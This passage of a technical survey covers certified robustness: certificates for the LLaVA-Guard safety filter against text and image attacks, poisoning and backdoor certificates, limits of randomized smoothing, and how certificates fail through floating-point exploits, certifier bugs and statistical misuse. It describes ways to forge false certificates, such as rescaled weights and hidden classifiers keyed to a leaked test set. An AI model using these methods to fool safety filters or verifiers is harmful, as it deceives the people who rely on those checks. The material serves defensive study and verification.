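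Delattre and colleagues tested the certificate on LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels combinations of text and image as safe or unsafe. They selected 400 text-image pairs from a collection of hateful memes. In each pair, the text and image are safe alone but unsafe together. The attacker can append tokens to the text and change the image. The table gives averages over 100 pairs for which at least one method certified something.

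| Certificate | Image radius (l2) | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint | 3.76, with one appended token | 3.07 |

The method certified 38% of the pairs with three appended tokens and an image radius of 0.5, but almost none with five or more tokens. When the attacker could change any token instead of only appending, the average budget was 0.33 tokens. Some of these failures are correct behaviour, because changing "love" to "hate" can reverse the meaning of a meme.

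The image radii depend heavily on an unusual decision rule. The filter labels a pair unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies look unsafe, instead of more than half. For an image-only attack, the radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(0.000046)), where p is the unsafe share. At σ = 1, a pair with p = 50% gets a radius of 3.91, whereas a majority vote would certify nothing for it. The low threshold makes certification easier, although Delattre and colleagues call it conservative. It would also flag a harmless pair if more than about one in 22,000 noisy copies looked unsafe. All 400 test pairs are unsafe, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

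The comparison with MMCert, an earlier method that randomly keeps parts of both text and image, is also uneven. MMCert reportedly certified none of 100 pairs because no unsafe share exceeded the threshold. But when it kept half of each input, the average unsafe share was 12%, which would be impossible if every pair's share were below 0.0046%, so that test must have used a much higher threshold.

The mathematics doesn't depend on these choices. In a simpler test on census records, the method certified over 30% of records at a radius of 1.9 in the numerical columns when no categories were changed, but none beyond 0.75 when two were. For the safety filter, computing the joint certificate takes about 500 seconds per pair on a fast graphics processor, compared with 156 for the image alone.

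### Altered training data

An attacker may also plant altered examples in the training data, then add a matching trigger to the input at prediction time. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* covers this by treating training and prediction as one function of the whole dataset and the test image. The threat model limits how many training examples the attacker can alter, how far each one's features can move, whether its label can change, and how far the test image can move. The attacker can't add or remove examples.

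The defender draws k of the n training examples at random with replacement, adds noise to them and to the test image, trains a model and records its answer. Repeating this thousands of times gives a vote. There are n^k possible draws, so the framework groups them by s, the number of altered examples they contain. With Gaussian noise, a group's distribution shifts by at most

√(s·ε² + τ²) / σ

standard deviations, where ε limits the change to each training example and τ the change to the test image. Averaging the divergences of these shifts over s bounds the divergence of the whole mixture.

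Suppose the attacker alters 1% of the examples by up to 0.5 each, and each of the defender's draws contains 100 examples with noise of σ = 1. About 63% of draws contain an altered example. If one altered example could do unlimited damage to a draw, no vote would be safe. The noise keeps the effect on each draw small, so the vote share can fall by at most about 15 percentage points. If the test image can also move by 0.5, the limit is about 27 points, so a share above 77% is safe.

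In one experiment, the models had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. The attacker could alter the test image and 2% of the training images, each by an l2 distance of up to 1. The framework certified over 45% of test images, while an earlier method that adds noise to the entire training set certified none once more than 0.5% of the training images could be altered. This improves on the earlier method but is not a useful level of protection, because a classifier that ignored its training data and always answered "1" would have a certified accuracy of about 52% on this task.

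Limiting feature changes helps only when the limit is small. On all ten MNIST digits, the certificates were much better when each altered image could move by at most 1, but at 2 they were hardly better than with no limit. Label noise helped only in two-class tasks. The defender has to train 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

In *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) try to cover both poisoning and test-time attacks without a vote. They treat training as a process that moves a model's weights step by step, and look for a barrier, a function that separates the weights an attacker can cause from unsafe ones. They train a neural network to represent this barrier, using a finite set of poisoned training runs. The certified radius holds with a stated confidence for runs like the sampled ones. An attacker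 who looks for an unusual way to poison the data may produce a run unlike any of these, so the guarantee is closer to a bound on the failure rate than to a proof for every allowed attack.

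## What limits how general a certificate can be?

Gaussian smoothing certifies l-infinity radii that shrink as the number of pixels grows, and using other noise has not fixed this. Three papers from early 2020 explain that the vote share alone gives too little information about the classifier, so the problem is not due to a weak proof.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose the base classifier adds up all d input values and returns class A if the total is below a threshold. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each value gives the total a standard deviation of σ√d, because positive and negative noise largely cancel. But an attacker who adds ε to every value shifts the total by εd. For a CIFAR-10 image with d = 3,072 and σ = 0.5, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 28. Adding 0.02 to every value shifts the total by about 61, which is enough to overturn a 98%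 vote.

A certificate that knows only the vote share must allow for this classifier. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, use it to bound what any noise can certify if each input value receives an independent draw from the same symmetric, continuous distribution. With two classes, the l-infinity radius is at most

σ / √(2d(1 − p_A)).

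At p_A = 0.99, this bound is 7.1σ/√d, while Gaussian noise certifies a radius of 2.3σ/√d. Other noise of this kind with the same σ can therefore certify a radius at most about three times as large.

Uniform noise is the best choice against l1 changes, but it does much worse than Gaussian noise against l-infinity changes. Its l-infinity radius stays below 2√3·σ/d even if the vote is unanimous. For σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, this limits the radius to about 0.14/255, compared with a radius of 5.4/255 for Gaussian noise with a 99% vote.

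### Any noise at all

Yang and colleagues prove a limit that also covers correlated noise and noise chosen separately for each input. They call a smoothing scheme useful if it meets two conditions:

- **Robustness.** If x and y are less than ε apart, any class with a vote share of at least 1/2 + s at x keeps at least 1/2 at y, whatever the base classifier.
- **Accuracy.** If x and y are at least 1 apart, there is some base classifier whose vote shares at x and y differ by at least ℓ.

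For two classes and a small enough ratio s/ℓ, they show that ε can't exceed the order of

min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2))

in the lp norm.

In the proof, smoothing maps each input to the distribution of its noisy copies. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference in vote share that any base classifier could produce between them. The robustness condition requires nearby inputs to have nearby distributions, and the accuracy condition requires distant inputs to have distant ones. The map must therefore roughly preserve distances, and the geometry of the two spaces limits how well it can do so.

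The limit is easiest to see when the effects of separate changes add up. Turning one pixel value from black to white is an l-infinity change of size 1, so it must move the distribution by at least ℓ. In the space of distributions, the sum of d such moves with random signs has an average length of at least about ℓ√d. Changing every value by ε, up or down, therefore moves the distribution by about εℓ√d. But this is still an l-infinity change of size ε, for which the robustness condition allows only a movement of order s. So ε can be no larger than about s/(ℓ√d). The full proof also handles maps whose effects don't add up, and replaces s/ℓ with its fourth root.

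For l-infinity, the scale of the radius is 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. That is about 4.6/255 for 3,072 values and 0.66/255 for 150,528. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so these figures are not ceilings, and the 32% that Zhang and colleagues certified on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 doesn't contradict it. The theorem does predict that radii should shrink about sevenfold from the smaller image size to the larger. For l1 and l2, it implies that the radius can't grow with image size.

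Yang and colleagues describe the accuracy condition as very mild, since any base classifier may be used to tell the two inputs apart. For l-infinity the condition is stronger than that suggests, because it includes pairs of images that differ in one pixel, a difference that a useful classifier can often ignore. Suppose the task is to separate bright pictures from dark ones, and two 224 by 224 images differ by 0.5 in every value. Their Euclidean distance is 194. Even with Gaussian noise of σ = 50, a classifier that compares average brightness gets 97% of the votes right and is certified to an l-infinity radius of 0.25. Noise that strong would destroy the detail needed to recognise objects, so the barrier still matters for most image tasks, but it doesn't limit all of them.

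Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, make no assumption about accuracy and instead ask how much noise a guarantee requires. They consider any single noise distribution that protects every base classifier whenever the lead in vote share exceeds δ. Such noise must look almost the same after any allowed shift, so it has to spread widely in many perpendicular directions. For l-infinity, its average variance per input value must be at least

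ε²d(1 − δ) / (800δ²).

The formula's growth with d matters more than its constant, which is too loose to be a practical guide. To certify 8/255 on a 224 by 224 image with a vote of 99% to 1%, the formula requires a standard deviation of only 0.06, while Gaussian smoothing needs 5.2.

| Result | Noise covered | What it assumes | Conclusion for l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Independent and identical for each value | Fixed σ | Radius at most of order σ/√d, with explicit constants |
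| Blum and colleagues | Any one distribution added to the input | Protection for every base classifier | Noise variance must grow in proportion to d |
| Yang and colleagues | Any, including noise that varies with the input | Two classes, and distant inputs stay distinguishable | Radius at most of order 1/√d, constants unspecified |

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes even l2 radii as shrinking with d. It relies on a bound that multiplies 5/√d by a typical length of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that length grows like √d, so the bound stays near 5σ for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and doesn't show that the radii shrink.

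### Learning more about the classifier

The barrier applies to certificates that use only the vote share. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) also uses the gradient, which is how fast that share changes as the input moves in each direction. Among all classifiers with the same vote share, the half-space from the Gaussian proof has the steepest gradient, so measuring a smaller gradient rules out that half-space.

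Suppose A has 90% of the votes and the gradient is zero. The worst remaining classifier returns A only between two parallel planes, one on each side of x. Using the gradient raises the certified l2 radius from 1.28σ to 1.64σ. With 99% of the votes, the gain is smaller, from 2.33σ to 2.58σ. The l-infinity radius would still shrink like 1/√d, because a zero gradient gives no information about direction. A steep gradient can help more. If it is as steep as possible, the classifier must be a half-space, so the exact distance to its boundary can be computed in every norm.

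Each additional derivative that a certificate uses rules out more classifiers. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that all the derivatives at one input would determine a Gaussian-smoothed classifier everywhere, so the barrier can't apply to certificates that use them all.

A program can estimate the gradient from the base classifier's answers alone, by averaging the noise vectors that lead to class A, but the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the input dimension d. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate 10 billion for a CIFAR image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet one. Certificates for l1 and l2 need only the gradient's length and largest entry, which take far fewer samples. An l-infinity certificate needs the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, which still takes the larger number. With 4 million samples, the l-infinity gains on CIFAR-10 were small, while the l1 radii improved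 considerably. The l1 radii were still smaller than those from uniform noise, but the same Gaussian-smoothed classifier kept its l2 guarantee, which uniform noise can't match.

*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also derives the largest radius provable from the vote share and gradient. To avoid the growing number of samples, it proposes a modified Gaussian smoothing with a related certificate. Another option is to measure many moments of the base classifier, which are averages of its answers weighted by functions of the noise. Yang and colleagues note that the f-divergence framework has a version of this, but that it is 100 times slower than methods based on the vote share.

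In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measure a second vote share under different noise, which may, for instance, include only vectors shorter than some length T. If A wins every vote there, that rules out any classifier that misclassifies a noticeable share of those nearby points. The program then searches for the worst classifier that fits both vote shares, allowing for the sampling error in each.

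This method certifies an l2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d for large enough d, provided the base classifier is right on practically all of the shortest Gaussian noise vectors, taken as some fixed fraction of the total. The radius is 7.8σ for an image with 150,528 values and corresponds to an l-infinity radius of 0.02σ at any image size. The proof also needs a smoothing noise whose length varies widely, so that many noisy copies fall near the image. With ordinary Gaussian noise, nearly all copies lie at the same distance from the image, and Li and colleagues show that the radius cannot grow this way.

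No finite sample can confirm that the classifier is always right near the image. Even 100,000 correct answers out of 100,000 prove only that it is right at least 99.993% of the time, at the usual failure probability. Li and colleagues find that allowing for even such a small share of errors quickly suppresses the radius's growth with √d. At practical sample sizes, double sampling therefore gives larger radii than the vote share alone but doesn't remove the barrier.

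A designer can also reduce the dimension d. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) smooths in a low-dimensional space that leaves out features with little statistical importance. An attacker can't change the prediction by altering only those features, but the classifier loses whatever information they carried.

### What convex bounds can't express

White-box methods avoid the barrier because they certify one particular network rather than every classifier with the same votes. But they have to approximate the network, which introduces other limits.

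Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, illustrate the problem with the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1. A network can compute it as

x2 + relu(x1 − x2).

The function max(x1, x2) can be written as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, its true maximum is 1. The input to the ReLU then ranges from −1 to 1, so the tightest upper line for that ReLU alone is (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. This gives an upper bound of (x1 + x2 + 1)/2 on the whole expression, which reaches 1.5. No other ReLU network that computes this function allows exact bounds either, if the method treats each ReLU separately. The limits are milder for functions of one variable, and *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that such methods can bound the convex piecewise linear ones exactly.

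A multi-neuron relaxation bounds several quantities together, so here it can use the constraint that relu(x1 − x2) is at most 1 − x2, which gives the correct maximum of 1. Mao and colleagues prove that even these relaxations can't give exact bounds for some networks. In their example, the first layers map a square of inputs to a triangle with two spikes, whose tips are at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The remaining layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is at least 1 everywhere on that shape. But any convex set that contains both tips also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the expression is zero. A method that encloses each layer's outputs in a convex set therefore can't prove a lower bound above zero.

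Scaling the output can make the error arbitrarily large. Treating several layers together doesn't solve the problem if the method covers only a fixed fraction of the network's depth at once, because adding layers that leave their inputs unchanged separates the two parts of the example again.

This theorem proves that bad networks exist, but it doesn't show that trained networks are usually like them. It also concerns exact bounds, while a certificate needs only a positive margin. Mao and colleagues show that any ReLU network can be rewritten so that a multi-neuron relaxation is exact, but their construction uses the exact answer, so it doesn't help to find that answer. The practical remedy is to split the problem into parts, as branch and bound does. Under Mao and colleagues' stopping rules, the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more parts in the worst case than a single-neuron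 one, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. Each part takes far more computation, though, so the total time may not fall.

Splitting can't be fast for every network either, because exact verification is computationally hard in the worst case. Proving robustness is the hard part, because anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network on it, but there is no known short proof, in general, that none exists.

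### What a larger perturbation set costs

More information or computing time can reduce the losses described so far, but another loss remains even with a perfect proof. Enlarging a perturbation set gives the attacker new options without removing any, so a classifier's true robust accuracy cannot rise.

Sometimes no classifier could do better, because a perturbation set contains images of two true classes, like the large ball around the tennis-ball photograph. A conflict also arises when the perturbation sets of two test images from different classes share a point. The classifier returns only one class at that point, so it can be both correct and robust on at most one of the two images. With norm balls of radius r, this happens whenever two images of different classes are no more than 2r apart. If a test set of 100 images contains ten separate pairs like this, no classifier can have a certified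 accuracy above 90%.

Covering several threat models makes such conflicts more likely. For example, two MNIST images of different classes might differ by 1 in a single pixel and by 0.1 in every other pixel. Their l1 balls of radius 1 don't intersect, and neither do their l-infinity balls of radius 0.1, so a classifier could be correct and robust on both images in either norm alone. But changing the single pixel in the first image produces a picture within 0.1 of the second image in every pixel. This picture is in both the first image's l1 ball and the second image's l-infinity ball, so no classifier can be correct and robust on both images in both norms.

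Attacks help to separate these real losses from those caused by a loose proof. The certified share for Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 network was 17.6 points below its ordinary accuracy. Attacks succeeded on images making up 16.8 of those points, so a better proof could have added at most 0.8. The successful attacks might reflect limited capacity or the conflict between norms in training, and a better network might resist them.

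When perturbations make the true classes overlap, only changing the threat model helps. An upright 6 rotated 90° one way can look the same as an upright 9 rotated 90° the other way, so no classifier can classify both correctly under every rotation of up to 90°. Limiting rotations to 50° removes this conflict.

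## How can a proved guarantee fail in use?

A certificate is a theorem about a mathematical function, but a deployed classifier is a program running on a real machine. Even if the theorem is correct, the guarantee can fail in use if the program does not compute exactly that function, the certifier contains a bug, the user violates a statistical assumption, or the theorem covers less than the user believes.

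### Rounding

Most proofs in this field treat numbers as exact, but computers usually use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.03 to a million and then subtracting the million gives 0.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, used floating-point rounding errors to produce a false smoothing certificate. Their base classifier takes a single number x, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result is exactly x. Practically every noisy copy of the input 210/255 passes this test, but only 46% of noisy copies of the input 0 do. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around 210/255, yet the smoothed classifier gives the other class at 0, which is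 0.82 away.

The Gaussian proof requires the noisy copies of two nearby inputs to overlap. In floating-point arithmetic, the last digits of a noisy copy can reveal which input the noise was added to, and this evidence accumulates over thousands of pixels. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10, Voráček and Hein built a classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, although each image has an adversarial example within distance 1. They warn that a dishonest company could hide such a classifier inside a normal network and switch it on only for a leaked test set.

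Their repair rounds the noisy pixel values to whole numbers and treats the rounding as part of the base classifier. Each pixel then has a finite list of possible noisy values, whose probabilities a program can calculate to any precision. The program uses random bits to sample from this list, so it never adds floating-point noise to a pixel. The network's own rounding needs no correction, because the theorem holds for any base classifier, including one that rounds. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the repaired method and the standard one both certified 50.2% of images at radius 0.5. The standard method took 9.82 seconds per image, while the repaired method took 9.87 seconds when it reused one set of noise for all images and 31.7 seconds when it generated fresh noise for each.

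White-box verifiers make rounding errors too. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found adversarial examples for 2,078 images of handwritten 0s and 1s, then ran β-CROWN, the bounding method inside α,β-CROWN, on a ball just large enough to include each example. It wrongly certified 53 of these balls. A verifier built on a commercial optimiser wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images on another small network. These errors lie at the edge of the certified balls, and some may come from rounding in the measured size of the attacker's change, which Jin and colleagues computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. For linear classifiers of digits, their attack's highest success rate fell from 23% to 0.16% when they used a guaranteed upper bound on that distance.

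To account for rounding error in the certified radius, Jin and colleagues compute an interval for the radius, round its lower end down and its upper end up at every step, and report the lower end. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is not sound, because the error grows with the number of operations and the size of the values, and it reached about 1,000 in one extreme linear example. The interval method corrects the certifier's calculation but not the rounding inside the network.

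### When the network itself rounds

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied rounding in the network's floating-point arithmetic. The test case was a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and that Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) had proved correct in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. The certifier approves an input if the margin exceeds L times the radius, where L is a Lipschitz bound on the margin. Such bounds are usually loose, so one might expect their slack to absorb the rounding errors.

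A proved guarantee doesn't always fail in use. Murray found false certificates for all three networks tested, but with 32-bit arithmetic their radii were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii people normally use, an attack found no false certificate on any test image.

An attacker who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and changed the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel and the Lipschitz bound stays the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within that distance that the running network classified differently.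 Similar networks for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 had at least 204 and 370 false certificates.

Murray's repair adds two error terms to the test. If m is the margin that the network actually computes at x, and ε is the radius, the certifier now requires

m > L·ε + E₁ + E₂.

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ bounds it at every other input in the ball. The proof starts with the computed margin at x and subtracts E₁ to get a lower bound on the exact margin there. It then subtracts L·ε to bound the exact margin at the altered input, and E₂ to bound the margin the network would compute at that input.

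The table gives the share of test images certified, whether or not the network classifies them correctly. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measurements to tighten the error terms.

| Data and l2 radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding covered | Rounding covered, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
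| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes mainly from the task. The bound on rounding errors grows with the length of the whole input vector, which for CIFAR-10 is about 207 times the certified radius. A network with the same architecture lost only 1.2 percentage points on handwritten character recognition, where the ratio is 35.

The repaired method certified nothing on the sabotaged networks or in 16-bit arithmetic, which many large models use. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and NNV among the tools that assume exact arithmetic, so their proofs concern an idealised network. For an ordinary network in 32-bit arithmetic, the difference from exact arithmetic probably matters only at the edge of the certified set, but it could matter at any radius if the network comes from an untrusted source.

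### Errors in the certifier

Competitions expose some wrong answers from verifiers, but only when someone finds a counterexample. Tobler and colleagues tried to rule out wrong answers by writing their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks code against a written specification. Their specification requires that whenever the certifier approves an output at radius ε, every input within Euclidean distance ε of the original gets the same class.

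While doing this, they found three exploitable faults in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues:

- **Rescaling.** To avoid dividing by zero, the code added a billionth to the length of each vector before rescaling it. With very small weights, this made the Lipschitz bound too low. An attacker can repeatedly halve the weights in one layer and double those in the next without changing what the network computes. After this treatment, an ordinary digit classifier had a reported certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.
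- **Ties.** The code approved any output in which all classes had the same score, at any radius, although such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for one.
- **Rounding.** For extremely small weights, the computed Lipschitz bound became zero, so the certifier approved everything.

The design was also flawed because the certifier needs an upper limit on how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector, but it used power iteration, which approaches the largest stretch factor from below. Tobler and colleagues replaced this with Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. The square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries is never less than its largest stretch factor. Multiplying the matrix's transpose by the matrix squares that factor, so a program can repeat this step n times, apply this bound to the result and take the square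 root n times. For the 2 by 2 identity matrix, whose stretch factor is 1, the bound is 1.41 at the start, 1.19 after one step and 1.0003 after ten.

The verified certifier approved almost as many MNIST test images at radius 0.3 as the unverified code did (95.74% compared with 95.76%). Computing the bounds for a CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours, which Murray later cut to about 20 seconds by using 64-bit arithmetic with a proved limit on its error.

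The Dafny proof covers fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms and takes a few facts of linear algebra as axioms. It also assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic, which is why Murray could still find false certificates. For the newer method, the Rocq proof assistant has checked the mathematics, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Neither certifier combines verified code with a proof that covers the network's rounding. Cullen and colleagues suggest building a shared, open code base, which could help all methods. It would be modelled on OpenDP, a differential-privacy project whose contributors check both code and proofs.

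### Using the same statistics many times

The usual failure probability of 0.1% per input allows an average of ten overstated radii in 10,000 inputs. There may be no adversarial example within an overstated radius, but there is no proof of that. A user who wants at most a 0.1% chance of even one overstated radius across all 10,000 inputs can lower the failure probability to one in ten million per input. This reduces the radius only slightly, for example from about 1.15 to 1.13 with σ = 0.5 and 99,000 votes out of 100,000.

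The usual calculation is valid for one run with a sample size fixed in advance. If someone certifies the same input 100 times and reports the largest radius, the failure probability can rise to 9.5%. Choosing the best of four noise levels for each input can raise the failure probability to 0.4%, in addition to the other problems of input-dependent noise.

Checking the result during a run can also invalidate the guarantee. If a program recalculates the Clopper–Pearson bound after every vote, stops only when the radius is large enough, and can run forever, the bound will eventually exceed the true vote share, however small the failure probability of a single check. Early stopping therefore needs a confidence sequence.

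Reusing one set of noise for many images is valid for each image separately, as Voráček and Hein point out, but the failures are no longer independent. The average number of failures is still at most ten in 10,000, but an unlucky set of noise could cause hundreds at once. The noise must also stay secret until the images and the network are fixed. An attacker who knows the 100,000 stored noise vectors could search for an input where those vectors produce an unusually high share of votes for one class.

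The votes must also come from a classifier whose output doesn't depend on earlier queries. Voráček and Hein give the example of a program that returns class 0 for its first million calls and class 1 afterwards. It could pass certification and then change every answer. A remote service has a similar weakness if its owner can replace the model after certification.

### What the guarantee means to its user

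Cullen and colleagues correctly point out that an already altered input can also get a certificate, but the certificate still has some use to a system that sees only the input it receives. Suppose a classifier returns A for negative numbers and B for positive ones, and an attacker moves the input from −0.5 to 1.5. The system returns B with a certified radius of 1.5, and nothing reveals the attack. However, the attacker had to move the input by 2, which is more than the radius. The same holds for any attack that changes the answer, so the user knows that either the original input would have received the same answer or it was changed by more than the radius.

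Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant against an attacker with a known limit, so they go too far when they argue that only the absence of a certificate is reliable information. Their objection is stronger when the attacker's limit is unknown or the change can't be undone, as with blur.

They also argue that certificates can help attackers by showing where adversarial examples can't be. This can make attacks outside the certified set easier, though the guarantee inside it still holds. An attacker who has the model can usually compute the radii anyway. If a service only answers queries, withholding the radius for each input is sensible, and the owner can still publish certified accuracy for a test set.

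Their third concern is that users will think "guaranteed" covers more than it does and neglect other protection. They cite research on how people understand privacy guarantees but no study of people who use robustness certificates, so the size of this problem is unknown. They also consider two replies, that partial protection is still useful and that today's readers are specialists. The first is right if users know which part is protected. The second is weak because specialists have themselves published certified radii that depend on an inexact search or on noise that changes with the input.

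### What a published certificate should state

A user can learn little from a radius alone because, as Cullen and colleagues point out, a ball of radius 2 may contain many other clean inputs or none. The table lists the minimum a user needs to know, using a hypothetical smoothed image classifier as the example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Perturbation set | All changes of Euclidean length below 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 |
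| Certified classifier | The majority vote of a named network under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 for every input, but not the network without noise |
| Abstention rate | No answer for 4% of clean test images with 1,000 copies per prediction, and possibly more under attack |
| Failure probability | 0.1% per image, from one run with 100,000 fresh samples |
| Arithmetic | Noisy pixels drawn as whole numbers, and the network run in 32-bit arithmetic on the same hardware and software as in use |

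For a deterministic white-box certificate, the failure probability is zero if the code is correct. Its arithmetic needs a fuller description, including the number format and whether the proof covers rounding in the network, the certifier or both. Murray cites work by Szász and colleagues on backdoors that activate when a computer adds numbers in a particular order or uses a particular precision. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can't rule out such a backdoor, but Murray's error bound covers every order of addition in the stated format.
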